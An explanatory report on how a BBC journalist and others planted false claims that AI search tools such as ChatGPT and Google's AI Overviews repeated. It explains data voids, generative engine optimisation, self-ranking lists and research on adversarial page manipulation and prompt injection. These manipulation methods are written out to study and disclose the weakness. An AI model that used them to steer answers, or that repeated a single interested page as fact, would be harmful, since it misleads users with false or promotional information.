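# How a journalist got ChatGPT and Google's AI to repeat a false claim, and what followed

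## How AI search tools turn web pages into answers

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published an article on his personal website that ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first. He had made up both the ranking and the South Dakota contest it was based on. He recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours.

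The tools that repeated his false claim are forms of AI search, software that looks up web pages and writes one answer from them. OpenAI's ChatGPT does this when it searches the web. So do Perplexity and Google's chatbot, Gemini. Google also places AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, at the top of many ordinary search results, and has a separate conversational mode, AI Mode, where the whole result is an AI-written answer. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described AI Overviews and AI Mode as one search experience.

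Many people see these answers. In May 2026 Google said that AI Overviews reached more than 2.5 billion users, according to Fortune (2026). The Gemini app reached 1 billion users in October, according to Pichai in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) specifies that this is a monthly figure. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February, the month of Germain's test, CTV News reported. By November 2 it had 1.2 billion, a figure the research firm Sacra attributes to Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI.

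These totals can count a person with several accounts or devices more than once, as OpenAI acknowledges in its own research, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). A lot of ChatGPT use also involves no web search. The AI Overviews figure is probably the most relevant, because people see those answers even when they only meant to use a search engine.

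### Learned answers and fetched answers

A language model, the software that writes the text in all of these tools, can answer a question from what it learned in training. During training, developers use an enormous body of text to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. This usually produces a good answer to a question about Plato's main ideas because, as Germain told Scientific American, "there's a million sources and they all say the same thing." The weights stay fixed after training ends, so a web page published later can't change an answer that comes from training alone.

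A model's weights contain nothing useful about yesterday's news or a restaurant that opened last week. AI search tools get round this by fetching web pages when a user asks a question and giving the model their text along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and they call the fetching step retrieval. The model writes its answer from the supplied pages, as a student might in an open-book exam. Its weights don't change, so the process starts afresh with the next user's question.

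Germain's article reached the AI tools through web search. Their training data didn't cover hot-dog-eating tech journalists, and Futurism explains that the trick specifically targets questions a tool has to search the web to answer.

### From question to answer

Companies publish little about how their tools choose sources, so outsiders know the process mostly in outline. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, by Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University (2026), describes four steps: software rewrites the question into search queries, a search engine retrieves candidate pages, another program re-scores them, and the model writes an answer with citations. A planted page, meaning one that somebody publishes so that AI search will repeat it, can fail at any of these steps.

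In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (large language models), Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) imagine a parent who asks whether a supplement named Ulvexa is safe for a child. Ulvexa is a hoax. Its seller picked a name that appeared nowhere online, then published a few pages about it.

**Rewriting the question.** Since the training text contained nothing on Ulvexa, the tool will probably search, and it begins by turning the parent's sentence into queries. The planted page has to match those queries. A page about Ulvexa matches a question that contains the word "Ulvexa", but if a parent asks which supplements are safe for children, that page competes with everything published on children's supplements. Guerra and colleagues therefore study only questions that already contain the seller's term or framing. They assume that something has already led the parent to it, such as a post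 in a parents' forum urging others to look up Ulvexa.

**Retrieval.** The search engine looks for matches in its index, the record of pages its crawlers have visited, and returns a ranked set of candidates. If no crawler has found the planted page, the search engine can't return it. The page's chances depend on its text and on its site, including the domain's age and reputation, whether search engines index it automatically, and how much presence it has elsewhere on the web. Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the practice of getting pages to rank high in these results. It is about as old as search engines, and much of it is legitimate. Some AI search tools run several rounds of searches before writing an answer, which gives a page more than one chance to appear.

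**Selection.** A program called a reranker scores the candidate pages for relevance and credibility, and the best of them go to the model. The planted page need not come first. A place in the first dozen may be enough, because AI search tools often cite many sources. When Liu and colleagues put the same questions to ten of these tools, ChatGPT averaged 12.6 citations per question, Google's AI 10.4, Perplexity just under 10, and Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, 52.

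The same measurements show that the tools cite some sites more often than others. Depending on the tool, the 20 most-cited domains received between 20.5% and 70.8% of all citations. Some frequently cited sites, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, consist largely of content that ordinary account holders can post or edit. Liu and colleagues tried 22 publishing platforms connected with frequently cited domains. On 15 of them, newcomers faced only low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting, and on 18, any review took minutes or there was no visible delay. Someone who plants a page can therefore use the reputation of an established site. How much that reputation affects which pages the tools cite is harder to say, because citation counts show which sites were cited but not why.

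Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, is the newer trade of getting a name or page mentioned or cited in AI-written answers. It involves changing a page's wording and layout and, increasingly, choosing where the page appears. Firms now sell packages that include writing, coordinated posting and monitoring of the answers. According to Guerra and colleagues, the researchers who coined the term, Aggarwal and colleagues, found that adding citations to a page could raise its presence in AI answers by up to 115.1%. That maximum applies to pages that the search had ranked fifth, and well-ranked pages have less to gain.

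**Writing.** The model uses the question and the retrieved passages to write a single answer. Earlier studies reviewed by Liu and colleagues found that tools visit some pages without citing them, and that the pages they do cite influence the answer to very different degrees. If other passages contradict the planted claim, the model has grounds to leave it out or add a warning, but it has no such grounds if the planted page is the only one on the subject.

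**Attaching links.** Guerra and colleagues sort the possible results for a page into four categories. A page is "cited" if the answer includes both its content and a link to it, "used" if only the content appears, "listed" if only the link appears, and "absent" if neither does. "Used" is arguably the worst for readers because they have no link to check the content against.

The links in an AI answer help only readers who follow them. Someone who finds Germain's article through an ordinary search can see that it is on his own website and that he ranked himself first, and so has good reason to doubt it. A results page can also contain warning signs, such as an odd mixture of blogs and fringe forums with no reputable outlet among them. An AI answer hides these signs by putting everything in the same even prose. Germain says that people click the links in AI answers less than they used to click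 search results, and that sometimes the linked page doesn't contain the claim at all. He also cites falls of as much as 70% in the traffic that Google sends to other sites for certain kinds of searches, which is decent evidence that people click less but doesn't show how many believe what they read.

### Data voids

The idea that missing information is itself a weakness comes from work on ordinary search engines. In 2016 danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft and founder of the institute Data & Society, was reading forums where people discussed how to beat Google by capturing terms that few others used. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, was watching conspiracy theorists and supplement salesmen refine the same techniques. He gave the phenomenon its name, as boyd recalls in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*. (Google, she adds, preferred "information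 gap", so as not to use a term from a Microsoft employee.)

A data void is a subject or search phrase on which the web holds little or no reliable information. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page was mostly material that weather, directory and property sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Hardly anyone searched for the place, so the engines had little data from earlier users about which results were good. Golebiewski and boyd judged that someone could get a new page onto the first screen of results by using the town's name and a little SEO. That placement mattered because fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the next screen.

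Some voids last only hours. When a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people rushed to search for a town that almost nobody had looked up before. Others had anticipated these searches and used Twitter and Reddit to connect the town, and then the gunman, with the left-wing Antifa movement. They influenced the first page of results before much accurate reporting was available. Later research also describes this and several other kinds of void, and Guerra and colleagues built their experiments on five kinds.

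A void helps a false page because a search engine returns the best match it has. A new page about "basketball" has to outrank an enormous number of established ones, while a page about "Ulvexa" has no competition. boyd writes that search engines at the time never responded with "there is not enough information here"; their designers had built them to return something. At the later steps of AI search, the reranker has no better page to put first, and the passages that reach the model contain no disagreement. A subject missing from the web was very likely missing from the model's training text too. With no other sources to compete against at any stage, a planted page may only have to exist and be found.

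An AI search tool could avoid giving the false answer by replying that it had found only one page, written by an interested party, and nothing to check it against. Designing tools to do this seems more promising than deleting bad pages. Golebiewski and boyd argued that deletion would not solve the problem, since new pages can surface as long as nothing better fills the gap.

### What a planted page is not

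People often describe planted pages in terms that belong to other failures of AI.

Language models sometimes invent facts, such as a court case or a medical study that appears in no source. When someone plants a false claim on a web page, the model may instead repeat that claim accurately. Readers can usually tell the two errors apart by looking for the source, although an answer can also combine them, for instance by adding invented details to a claim from a real page.

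Germain's ranking reached the AI tools' answers through web search. This kind of manipulation is commonly confused with poisoning training data. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), appeared the same month as Germain's article and introduced the hot dog story by saying that creating a website is all such poisoning takes. To poison training data, someone has to get false text into the material from which a model learns, then wait for a company to train a model on it and release it. Germain's ranking appeared in answers in less than a day, far too soon for that. If a planted page disappears, a search tool can no longer fetch it once the index has caught up, but a poisoned model would keep producing the falsehood until its developer corrected or replaced it. The distinction can blur over time, because developers gather much of their training text from the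 web and a planted page that stays up could end up in it.

Prompt injection means placing instructions to the model inside the material it processes. For example, a web page might contain instructions, invisible to human visitors, for any AI reading it to drop its task and recommend a certain product. The attack works if the model follows them. A page planted to spread a false claim contains no such instructions. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction. Their test posts were written to pass as normal evidence, and the publisher needed only an ordinary account on a public website. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss such a page. To catch it, the tool has to judge whether the claim is true, or at least whether anyone without a stake in it agrees.

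## False claims that AI search repeated before 2026

In May 2024, within two weeks of opening to everyone in the United States, Google's AI Overviews advised some people to mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into their pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. The advice came from an 11-year-old Reddit post by a user called Fucksmith, as 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* pointed out. The post was a joke. Its author recommended Elmer's school glue and promised "a little unique flavor", according to The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post*. Another answer falsely claimed that geologists recommended eating one rock a day, according to BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks*.

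Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from later that month, explains both errors. Hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before screenshots of the answer spread, and hardly any web pages took the question seriously. One apparent exception was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Google described this lack of serious pages as a data void.

The glue answer is harder to excuse because plenty of cooking sites explain how to keep cheese on a pizza, yet the tool used a joke from Reddit. The model hadn't generated a new false claim in either case. No one had set out to fool it either, since the Reddit post was about a decade older than AI Overviews.

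Google made more than a dozen changes. It limited satire, restricted user-generated content where it could mislead, and stopped showing AI Overviews for some kinds of question. Fortune (2024) reported that the marketing firm BrightEdge found AI Overviews fell from 84% to 15% of the searches it tracked. Google disputed the figures and called the sample unrepresentative.

In June the developer Colin McMillen searched for how much glue to add to pizza, and an AI answer again recommended adding it. 9to5Google reported that this time the answer drew on news articles about the original mistake. The articles were accurate, but the tool used them as sources for the same bad advice. Google soon switched off AI answers for that search as well.

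### Rewriting pages for AI search

Website owners wanted to know how to get their pages into AI answers. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment on how to do it. They built a simple AI search tool that fetched Google's top five results for a question and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, write an answer with citations. For each of 1,000 test questions, they picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in nine ways, and compared the answers.

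The researchers measured a page's visibility by the share of an answer's words that were in sentences citing it. If those sentences made up 40 of an answer's 200 words, the page started with a score of 20%. When a sentence cited several pages, the researchers divided its words equally among them. They also gave more weight to sentences near the top, because people are more likely to read those. An unaltered page scored 19.3 on average.

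| Change to the page | Visibility score | Difference from an unaltered page |
|---|---|---|
| Added quotations | 27.2 | +41% |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| More fluent wording | 24.7 | +28% |
| Added citations | 24.6 | +27% |
| Technical terms | 22.7 | +18% |
| Simpler language | 22.0 | +14% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% |
| Unusual words | 20.5 | +6% |
| More keywords from the question | 17.7 | −8% |

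The paper's headline figure, a gain in visibility of up to 40%, comes from adding quotations. Stuffing a page with keywords, an old SEO trick, slightly reduced visibility. On Perplexity, a live commercial tool, quotations raised visibility by about a fifth.

The experiment held the five sources fixed, so it measured these gains only for pages the search had already found and couldn't show whether rewriting helps a page get retrieved. The pages also share a single answer, so when one gains visibility, others lose it. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the top-ranked page lost 30.3% of its visibility on average.

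The score doesn't depend on whether the added material is true, even though a language model asked to add statistics may invent them. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, applied the statistics method to product descriptions for 80 fictional brands, then used a program to check the numbers against each product's specifications. The program flagged all 80 descriptions for figures that the specifications contradicted or didn't support.

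Kong and colleagues also tested five rewriting methods on 2026 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They gave each tool links to live pages for six products that were identical except for their wording and tiny price differences. A method that repeatedly adjusts the text in response to AI rankings came first for 66% to 76% of brands, depending on the tool. Any two tools ranked the same product first for only 49% to 66% of brands. Wording can therefore still affect which product a tool ranks first when it has opened near-identical pages. This doesn't show that rewriting improves visibility in general, and tests in October 2026 found no detectable effect from the page features recommended in GEO. The GPT-3.5 percentages are best treated as historical results.

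### Steering a recommendation

Aggarwal and colleagues wanted to help honest publishers, whereas *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) examined what a dishonest seller could do. The ETH Zurich researchers published 50 pages for invented cameras, books and other products, some with text designed to sway the model. They then asked two live tools, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity, to recommend products from those pages.

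In one test, that text made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a camera as a comparable invented one. In another, the invented cameras competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time without manipulation and 59.4% with it, against 57.9% for the real ones, so a brand's reputation gave it little protection.

Most of this was prompt injection, so it is only indirect evidence about pages that merely contain a false claim. But Nestaas and colleagues sometimes succeeded on search tools with promotional text that addressed the model without explicitly instructing it. With plugins, the add-on services that a model can choose to call, wildly exaggerated claims were enough. Blocking hidden instructions would therefore not fully solve the problem.

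The researchers also had four sellers compete. Each seller gained by manipulating its page, whatever the others did, but when all four did so, each got fewer recommendations than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it gives honest sellers a reason to manipulate their pages too. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that the researchers used through Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when given several manipulated pages.

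The invented pages didn't rank well in ordinary searches, so for most tests the researchers told the tools to search their website, which few real shoppers would do. They got similar effects from some broader questions, but the main figures measure what happens after a tool has retrieved a page. They reported the weakness to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was building further protections. Both tools have changed a great deal since.

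### The Google update that never happened

The next false claim turned up in an ordinary query rather than an experiment. In September 2025, Lily Ray, an SEO consultant, asked Perplexity for the latest news about search. Ray (2026) recalls in *The AI Slop Loop* that the answer described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update". Core updates are broad changes to the way Google ranks pages, and SEO agencies follow them closely because a client can lose much of its traffic overnight. Ray knew that Google hadn't named one in years. Perplexity had cited two AI-written articles from marketing agencies' blogs. "The snake is eating its own tail," she wrote on X on September 26, in a post that Stan Ventures reproduces.

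Google's public list of ranking updates shows core updates in March and June 2025 but none in September. However, Google was rolling out an anti-spam update for most of that month. Google's *August 2025 spam update* (2025) dates it from August 26 to September 22. Some sites' rankings may well have changed, which would have made a story about a big change easier to believe.

Later posts added details to the story. An early blog post, *Google's September 2025 Algorithm Update Destroyed Traditional SEO Overnight* (2025), described marketers waking on September 13 to find their strategies obsolete. In October, LeadAdvisors' *Google September Core Update* (2025) called "Perspective" a code name and added a tiebreaker that rewards first-hand experience. In late November, Yhuel (2025), in *Google's September 2025 Update*, listed three "pillars" of the update for publishers and advised them to have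 humans fact-check anything written by AI.

Ray theorizes that false claims spread through what she calls the AI slop loop. A language model makes up a detail in an article it writes. Other sites automatically copy and rewrite new content, so the detail soon appears on many pages. An AI search tool then finds several sources that seem to agree and presents the claim as fact, and its answers provide material for more articles.

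The later steps have decent support, since Perplexity did cite AI-written pages and those pages resemble one another enough to suggest copying. The first step is a guess, because nobody has shown which page came first or whether a model or a person invented the update. Ray probably also puts too much weight on repetition. In her January 2026 test, a single page about a different fake update got that claim into AI Overviews within a day.

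Repetition may matter more for how long a false claim lasts. Someone who plants a single page can delete it, but no one controls dozens of copies on unrelated sites. Ray reported that in April 2026, ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews all still described the "Perspectives" update as real. When she questioned a model further, it seemed to detect that the update had never happened.

*I watched an SEO fake a Google update* (Bernstein, 2026) wrongly states that Ray invented the "Perspectives" update and planted it in a handful of blog posts. Ray had exposed the hoax, and Bernstein seems to have confused it with her January test. AI search tools can now retrieve an article that blames her for the hoax.

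### The paperweight company that never existed

*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes a test that planted false claims and compared the results across AI tools. Mateusz Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells SEO software, including a product that tracks what AI tools say about a brand. He invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei, a name that returned no results on Google. He built it a website in about an hour and priced one paperweight at $8,251.

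He then put 56 questions to eight AI products: two versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot, Grok and Google's AI Mode. Most questions were based on a false premise, such as a celebrity endorsement or a defective batch. With only the company's website online, the two ChatGPT versions handled 53 or 54 of the 56 correctly. Answers from Gemini and AI Mode often cast doubt on the company's existence. Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions, confusing Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi.

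For the second round, Makosiewicz added an official FAQ that denied various rumours and declined to give production figures. He also planted three accounts that contradicted the FAQ and one another. A glossy blog post put the workshop in "Nova City", California, and a supposed insider on Reddit put it in Seattle. The third, a fake investigation on the publishing platform Medium, debunked some of the other claims, then introduced a fictional founder called Jennifer Lawson and a fictional warehouse in Portland.

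When Makosiewicz asked the same 56 questions again, Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in roughly 37% to 39% of their answers. Gemini now stated without caveat that Lawson had founded the company in Portland. The two ChatGPT versions did so in under 7% of their answers and cited the FAQ in 84%. Makosiewicz concluded that "the most detailed story wins, even if it's false."

Roger Montti disputed this later that month in Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else*. He counted 49 of the 56 questions as leading. One asked for the defect rate of Xarumei's glass paperweights, which presupposes that the company makes them and that some are faulty. The planted pages included names and numbers that answered such questions, while the FAQ mostly did not. Montti also argued that because Xarumei had no history, reviews or links from other sites, there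 was no reason for an AI tool to treat its website as more official than the other three sources.

The leading questions probably inflated the totals, so 37% to 39% is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would get a false answer. But Gemini's answers went from casting doubt on the company to naming its founder, and the new pages are the obvious explanation. The leading questions can't explain that change, because Makosiewicz asked the same ones in both rounds.

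Montti is right about the FAQ. Makosiewicz's false sources gave specific details that the official page withheld, so his experiment can't show whether the tools favour detail over truth or just use the only answer available. A fairer test would have included a founder, address and staff numbers on the official site. Montti is also right that we can't conclude much from the result about a company like Levi's, which has decades of coverage.

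He goes too far when he says the experiment contained no truth or lies. There was no workshop in Portland, so a tool's answer that there was one is false, regardless of the FAQ's standing.

Montti has the stronger argument about Claude, which never repeated a planted claim but also never managed to read any of the pages, so its score doesn't show that it resisted the false ones. He is too generous to Perplexity, which confused Xarumei with Xiaomi. He treats this as a sensible guess at a misspelling, but by Makosiewicz's account Perplexity insisted that Xarumei made smartphones when it could have asked what the user meant.

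Neither man's explanation fits ChatGPT's result very well, since it was asked the same questions and largely stuck to the unhelpful FAQ. Two months later it repeated Germain's hot dog ranking, possibly because no page contradicted him.

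## The hot dog page of February 2026

Germain got the idea for his page from Lily Ray, the SEO consultant who had caught Perplexity describing a Google update that never happened. In January 2026 she made up another one to see whether AI search would repeat it. She had an AI tool write the article, posted it on her personal blog, and added a joke that Google had "approved the update between slices of leftover pizza."

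By the next day, Ray recounts, AI Overviews described the update as real. When she asked about the pizza, it repeated that detail too and connected it to Google's trouble with pizza questions in 2024, when AI Overviews recommended glue. The true event made the invented one sound better researched. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but warned that the announcement didn't match Google's official communications.

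The claim could be checked against Google's public list of its ranking updates. ChatGPT's warning suggests that a tool can make that comparison, but Google's own AI Overviews simply confirmed the update.

The experiment soon confused a stranger. On January 26, foxyalicia (2026) wrote in *Google AI Reporting on Fake Core Update News Reports*, a thread on the forum WebmasterWorld, that Google's AI had given detailed information about an "Authenticity Update" that had supposedly begun on January 14. The poster had checked Google's list of updates and not found it, but Ray, "purportedly an expert", was calling it official. The poster asked, "What's an average publisher like me expected to believe?"

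Ray replied the same day that there had been no update and that she had set the page so search engines would stop listing it. She later deleted it because news feeds and other sites were still spreading the story. She says hers was the only site making the claim when AI Overviews first repeated it. Other sites may have made it later, since foxyalicia complained of several sites with fake update stories near the top of Google's results. Some of the details in that AI answer could have come from those sites.

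Ray also wondered whether her blog had an unfair advantage. Many other sites link to it and it is well known in the SEO trade, which is likely to help it rank highly in search engines. Someone had to try the same thing on a site with no standing to find out whether that mattered.

### Twenty minutes' work

Germain had such a site, and it got little traffic. He calls it "basically a business card" in On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a public radio interview from May 2026, and says he found it hard to believe that a single article could change Google's answers.

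Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". It claimed that competitive hot dog eating was a popular hobby among technology reporters, and it based its ranking on the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which doesn't exist. Germain put himself first with 7.5 hot dogs, which Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out is a modest total for a professional. The other places went to invented reporters and real ones who had let him use their names. dev.ua's *BBC journalist hacks ChatGPT and Gemini in 20 minutes* names two of the real reporters, Drew Harwell of the Washington Post and Nicky Woolf, who presents a podcast with Germain.

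The page copied a common marketing format, the "best of" list in which the publisher ranks itself first. Landymore's *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* quotes Harpreet Chatha, who runs the SEO consultancy Harps Digital, describing the commercial version to the BBC. In his example, a shoe company publishes a list of the best waterproof shoes for 2026 with its own brand first and other brands in places two to six. Chatha said Google and ChatGPT are then likely to cite the list.

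Germain wanted a subject silly enough to attract attention. He told Scientific American that he ruled out "the best tech reporter" because it was "maybe not ethical." Hot dogs were also a much safer choice than Google updates, which site owners worry about and look up. Gizmodo checked Google's data on searches for the subject and found a flat line, and Google later emphasized how few people would ever ask about it.

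The same choice made the test easier to pass. Ray's article had to compete with an official list, while Germain's had no competition. Because Germain changed the subject as well as the site, comparing the two tests can't show how much a site's reputation matters. But his result does answer Ray's narrower question by showing that a site needs no particular standing to get a false claim into AI answers, at least when no other page covers the subject.

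### What the tools answered

Less than 24 hours later, the Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were all repeating the ranking. Claude "wasn't fooled", according to Germain's BBC article, as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026). In under a day, a crawler had found a new page on a site that few people visit, a search engine had indexed it, and the tools had retrieved it and treated its claims as true.

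Germain asked his question several times and had other people ask it too. According to dev.ua's account of his article, Gemini gave no source for its answer. The other tools linked to his page but rarely mentioned that it was the only page on the internet about the subject. In Guerra and colleagues' terms, Gemini "used" the page and the other tools "cited" it.

A link makes an answer look researched, but a single link gives readers little indication of whether other pages agree with it. Landymore notes that Germain also pointed to a study in which people were 58% less likely to click a link when an AI Overview appeared above it.

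Gizmodo says that Claude, which didn't repeat the false claim, was either more discerning or slower to catch on. Claude could have read the page and recognised it as nonsense. It could also have answered without searching, or searched an index that didn't yet include the page, and in either case the result wouldn't show how it handles a false page once it finds one. Makosiewicz's paperweight test had the same problem, because Claude never managed to read his pages.

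Claude may also have avoided the false claim by chance. A tool that repeats a false claim half the time has a one in eight chance of avoiding it three times in a row. We can't rule this out without knowing how often Germain and his helpers asked Claude.

### "This is not satire"

Some early answers noted that the ranking might be a joke. Germain told On Point that this depended on when and how someone asked. He therefore edited the article to say "this is not satire." In the passage Schneier quotes, Germain writes that for a while after that, "the AIs seemed to take it more seriously."

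Landymore reports that the edit "seemed to do the trick", which is a little stronger than what Germain wrote. The answers already varied before Germain changed anything, and he doesn't say how many joke warnings he got before and after, so a few serious answers in a row could easily be luck. If the edit did work, it's one of the more worrying details in the story, because the tools treated a page's description of itself as evidence that the page was reliable, and anyone planting a false claim can add such a line for free.

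The joke warnings are still mildly encouraging. No other page contradicted Germain, so something in the article itself must have triggered them, presumably the absurdity of a hot dog championship for technology reporters. That wouldn't help much against a planted page about accounting software, because a dull lie contains nothing obviously suspicious. People who plant pages for money have every reason to write that kind of lie.

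Germain ran a second test with a list of the best hula-hooping traffic police. He invented the officers, assigned them to police departments and explained why each was famous. When he published his BBC article, chatbots were still praising Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez.

This second test produced the best-documented answer of the affair. In an early March episode of Scientific American's podcast, Kendra Pierre-Louis interviewed Germain, searched Google for "best traffic cops at Hula-Hooping" and read out the result. The AI Overview had pulled up Germain's website. It described Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland as using hoops to direct traffic and reduce accidents, and Rodriguez, now placed in Miami, as keeping three hoops spinning while managing traffic.

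For this example, we have the exact question, the answer, and a witness other than Germain. The BBC had already reported that the list was made up, but it did so in one short passage of a long article about hot dogs. That evidently did little to help someone who asked about hula-hoops.

### Asking again

Several other people repeated the hot dog question after the BBC article came out, and they got strikingly different answers.

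Gizmodo asked Google which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs. The AI Overview replied that no prominent ones were known for it. When prompted further, it mentioned a case of misinformation about a journalist but didn't name Germain or link to either of his articles. ChatGPT made up a list of hypothetical champions, with the veteran tech journalist Kara Swisher in first place. When Gizmodo asked for real information, ChatGPT named Germain, dismissed his title as coming from a single misleading or humorous source, and linked to his page and several follow-ups.

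On February 23, eDiscovery Today asked ChatGPT a similar question. ChatGPT replied that there was no known ranking and suggested five journalists who might do well, without mentioning Germain's article. Gemini mentioned the article but called it satirical. Late that night, AI Overviews was still repeating the false claim, according to The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026), even though several outlets had explained the trick by then.

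These checks don't contradict one another, because the people who ran them worded their questions differently, asked on different days and used different tools, and a language model can give different answers to the same question. A single answer therefore tells us little. Someone who tried the question once in late February could have concluded that Google had fixed the problem, or that it had done nothing.

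Gizmodo took the changed answers as a sign that the companies had noticed the hoax, and they may have. Germain told On Point that Google's answer changed shortly after he contacted the company, though he also said that the false one lasted for weeks. But the answers could also have improved without any action by Google or OpenAI. Before the BBC article, a search on the subject found one page. Afterwards, it found that page along with a growing number of articles explaining that it was a hoax. ChatGPT's links to the follow-up articles fit this explanation well.

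AI answers can reflect new coverage within hours. Schneier posted about the experiment at 7:01 a.m. on February 25. Less than four hours later, an anonymous reader pasted into the comments an answer from Grok that called Germain's article deliberately fake and listed Schneier's blog among the places that had covered it. By May, when the presenter of On Point asked the question on air, Google's answer described the idea as a deliberate internet hoax and cited Germain. Germain joked that he had helped Google with this particular piece of misinformation by writing about it. He had revealed the hoax himself on the BBC, which most people who plant a false page won't do.

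Articles written to debunk Germain's claim also seem to have helped him keep his title against a rival. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published her own article about a later contest in Paris and put herself first, but one of the tools (Germain couldn't remember whether it was Google's or ChatGPT) still named him as the reigning champion. He told Scientific American that he probably had more "search engine juice" because his page now had the BBC article and some blog posts behind it.

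People rarely report planted pages that fail. Notopoulos's failed attempt was reported because Germain's success had already made the subject newsworthy. Others may have tried similar tricks before him, failed and told no one, so the known cases probably make the trick look more reliable than it is.

Germain published no log of his questions and the answers, and no success rate for any tool, so his test can't show how often ChatGPT repeats planted pages or which tools are most easily misled. It does show that one person with no special access could get the tools to repeat a false claim within a day. One clear success is enough to establish that, and there were several. Ray had done the same a few weeks earlier on a different site, and both Pierre-Louis and The Donut saw false answers for themselves.

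### Gummies, clinics and gold

Germain says in the article that he also reviewed dozens of serious examples of businesses using AI answers to promote themselves or spread misinformation. He had planted none of these, so they are evidence that businesses were already doing this.

In one case, a cannabis gummy brand got an AI tool to say its products were "free from side effects", which Gizmodo notes is untrue. No independent source supported the claim. Germain seems to have been referring to this case or a similar one in later interviews. He told Scientific American about reviews of a medical product that came from a fake study a company had put online, and he told On Point about a supplement company that dismissed serious health concerns, after which the AI called its product completely safe. He didn't name the product in either interview, so all three accounts could describe the same case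 or different ones.

The gummies are the closest serious parallel to the hot dogs. Few people other than the seller are likely to have written about one brand's side effects, so a question that names the brand leads mostly to the seller's own pages. Unlike with the hot dogs, a person might act on the answer. Someone who takes other medicines, for example, could reasonably decide from it that they didn't need to ask a doctor.

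In the second case, Chatha showed the BBC Google's AI results for "best hair transplant clinics in Turkey". Landymore reports that the information came straight from press releases on distribution services, which charge companies to circulate their announcements online. The third case involved gold IRAs, American retirement accounts that hold gold. When someone asked for the best companies offering them, the results again came from press releases promoting the companies that ranked highly, according to Gizmodo. Germain told Scientific American that some financial answers also drew on sponsored content, which companies pay publishers to run.

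Many people write about hair transplants and retirement savings, so a new page on either subject has to compete with many others. The hot dog page therefore does little to explain how a clinic or a gold dealer gets into an AI answer. They may well do it partly by paying for distribution, which can put one announcement on many sites and make the sites appear to agree. These two cases suggest that promotional text can reach AI answers even on subjects that many other pages cover.

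The clinic and gold company examples are weaker evidence of deception than the gummies claim, which we know was false. We know only that the praise for the clinics and gold companies came from interested parties, and a clinic that praises itself in a press release might still be good. Germain told On Point that a clinic had "obviously manipulated" the Turkish results, and he may be right. But companies were paying to distribute press releases long before AI search, so finding one behind an answer doesn't prove that anyone wrote it with AI in mind. Either way, readers are badly served because they get an advertisement that looks like neutral advice.

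Germain also says this kind of manipulation is happening "on a massive scale". The main figure he gave Scientific American came from a study he didn't name. He said that in something like 44% of cases where people ask ChatGPT for the best of something, it cites a list in which a company ranks itself. If that is accurate, ChatGPT routinely uses such lists as sources for its recommendations. The figure doesn't measure how many of the lists contain anything false, or how often ChatGPT recommends the company that wrote the list.

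## The dispute over what the test showed, February to April 2026

Google told the BBC that Germain had asked a question hardly anyone would ask. According to his article, the company said its ranking systems keep results "99% spam-free". It also said that very uncommon searches can produce poor results because of data voids, and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases. OpenAI said it takes steps to disrupt and expose covert attempts to influence its tools. Both companies pointed out that they warn users their tools can make mistakes. Speaking to Scientific American, Germain summed up their reply as "we already know about this, and we're working on it."

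Google was defending its own product, but its critics in the article also had services to sell. Ray works for the marketing agency Amsive and Chatha runs a consultancy, so businesses worried about AI answers are potential clients for both. Ray has also done some consulting for Futurism, as Landymore disclosed when he covered the story there. These interests are a good reason to check their claims against data that other people collected, though they don't make anyone wrong.

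### How much rare questions matter

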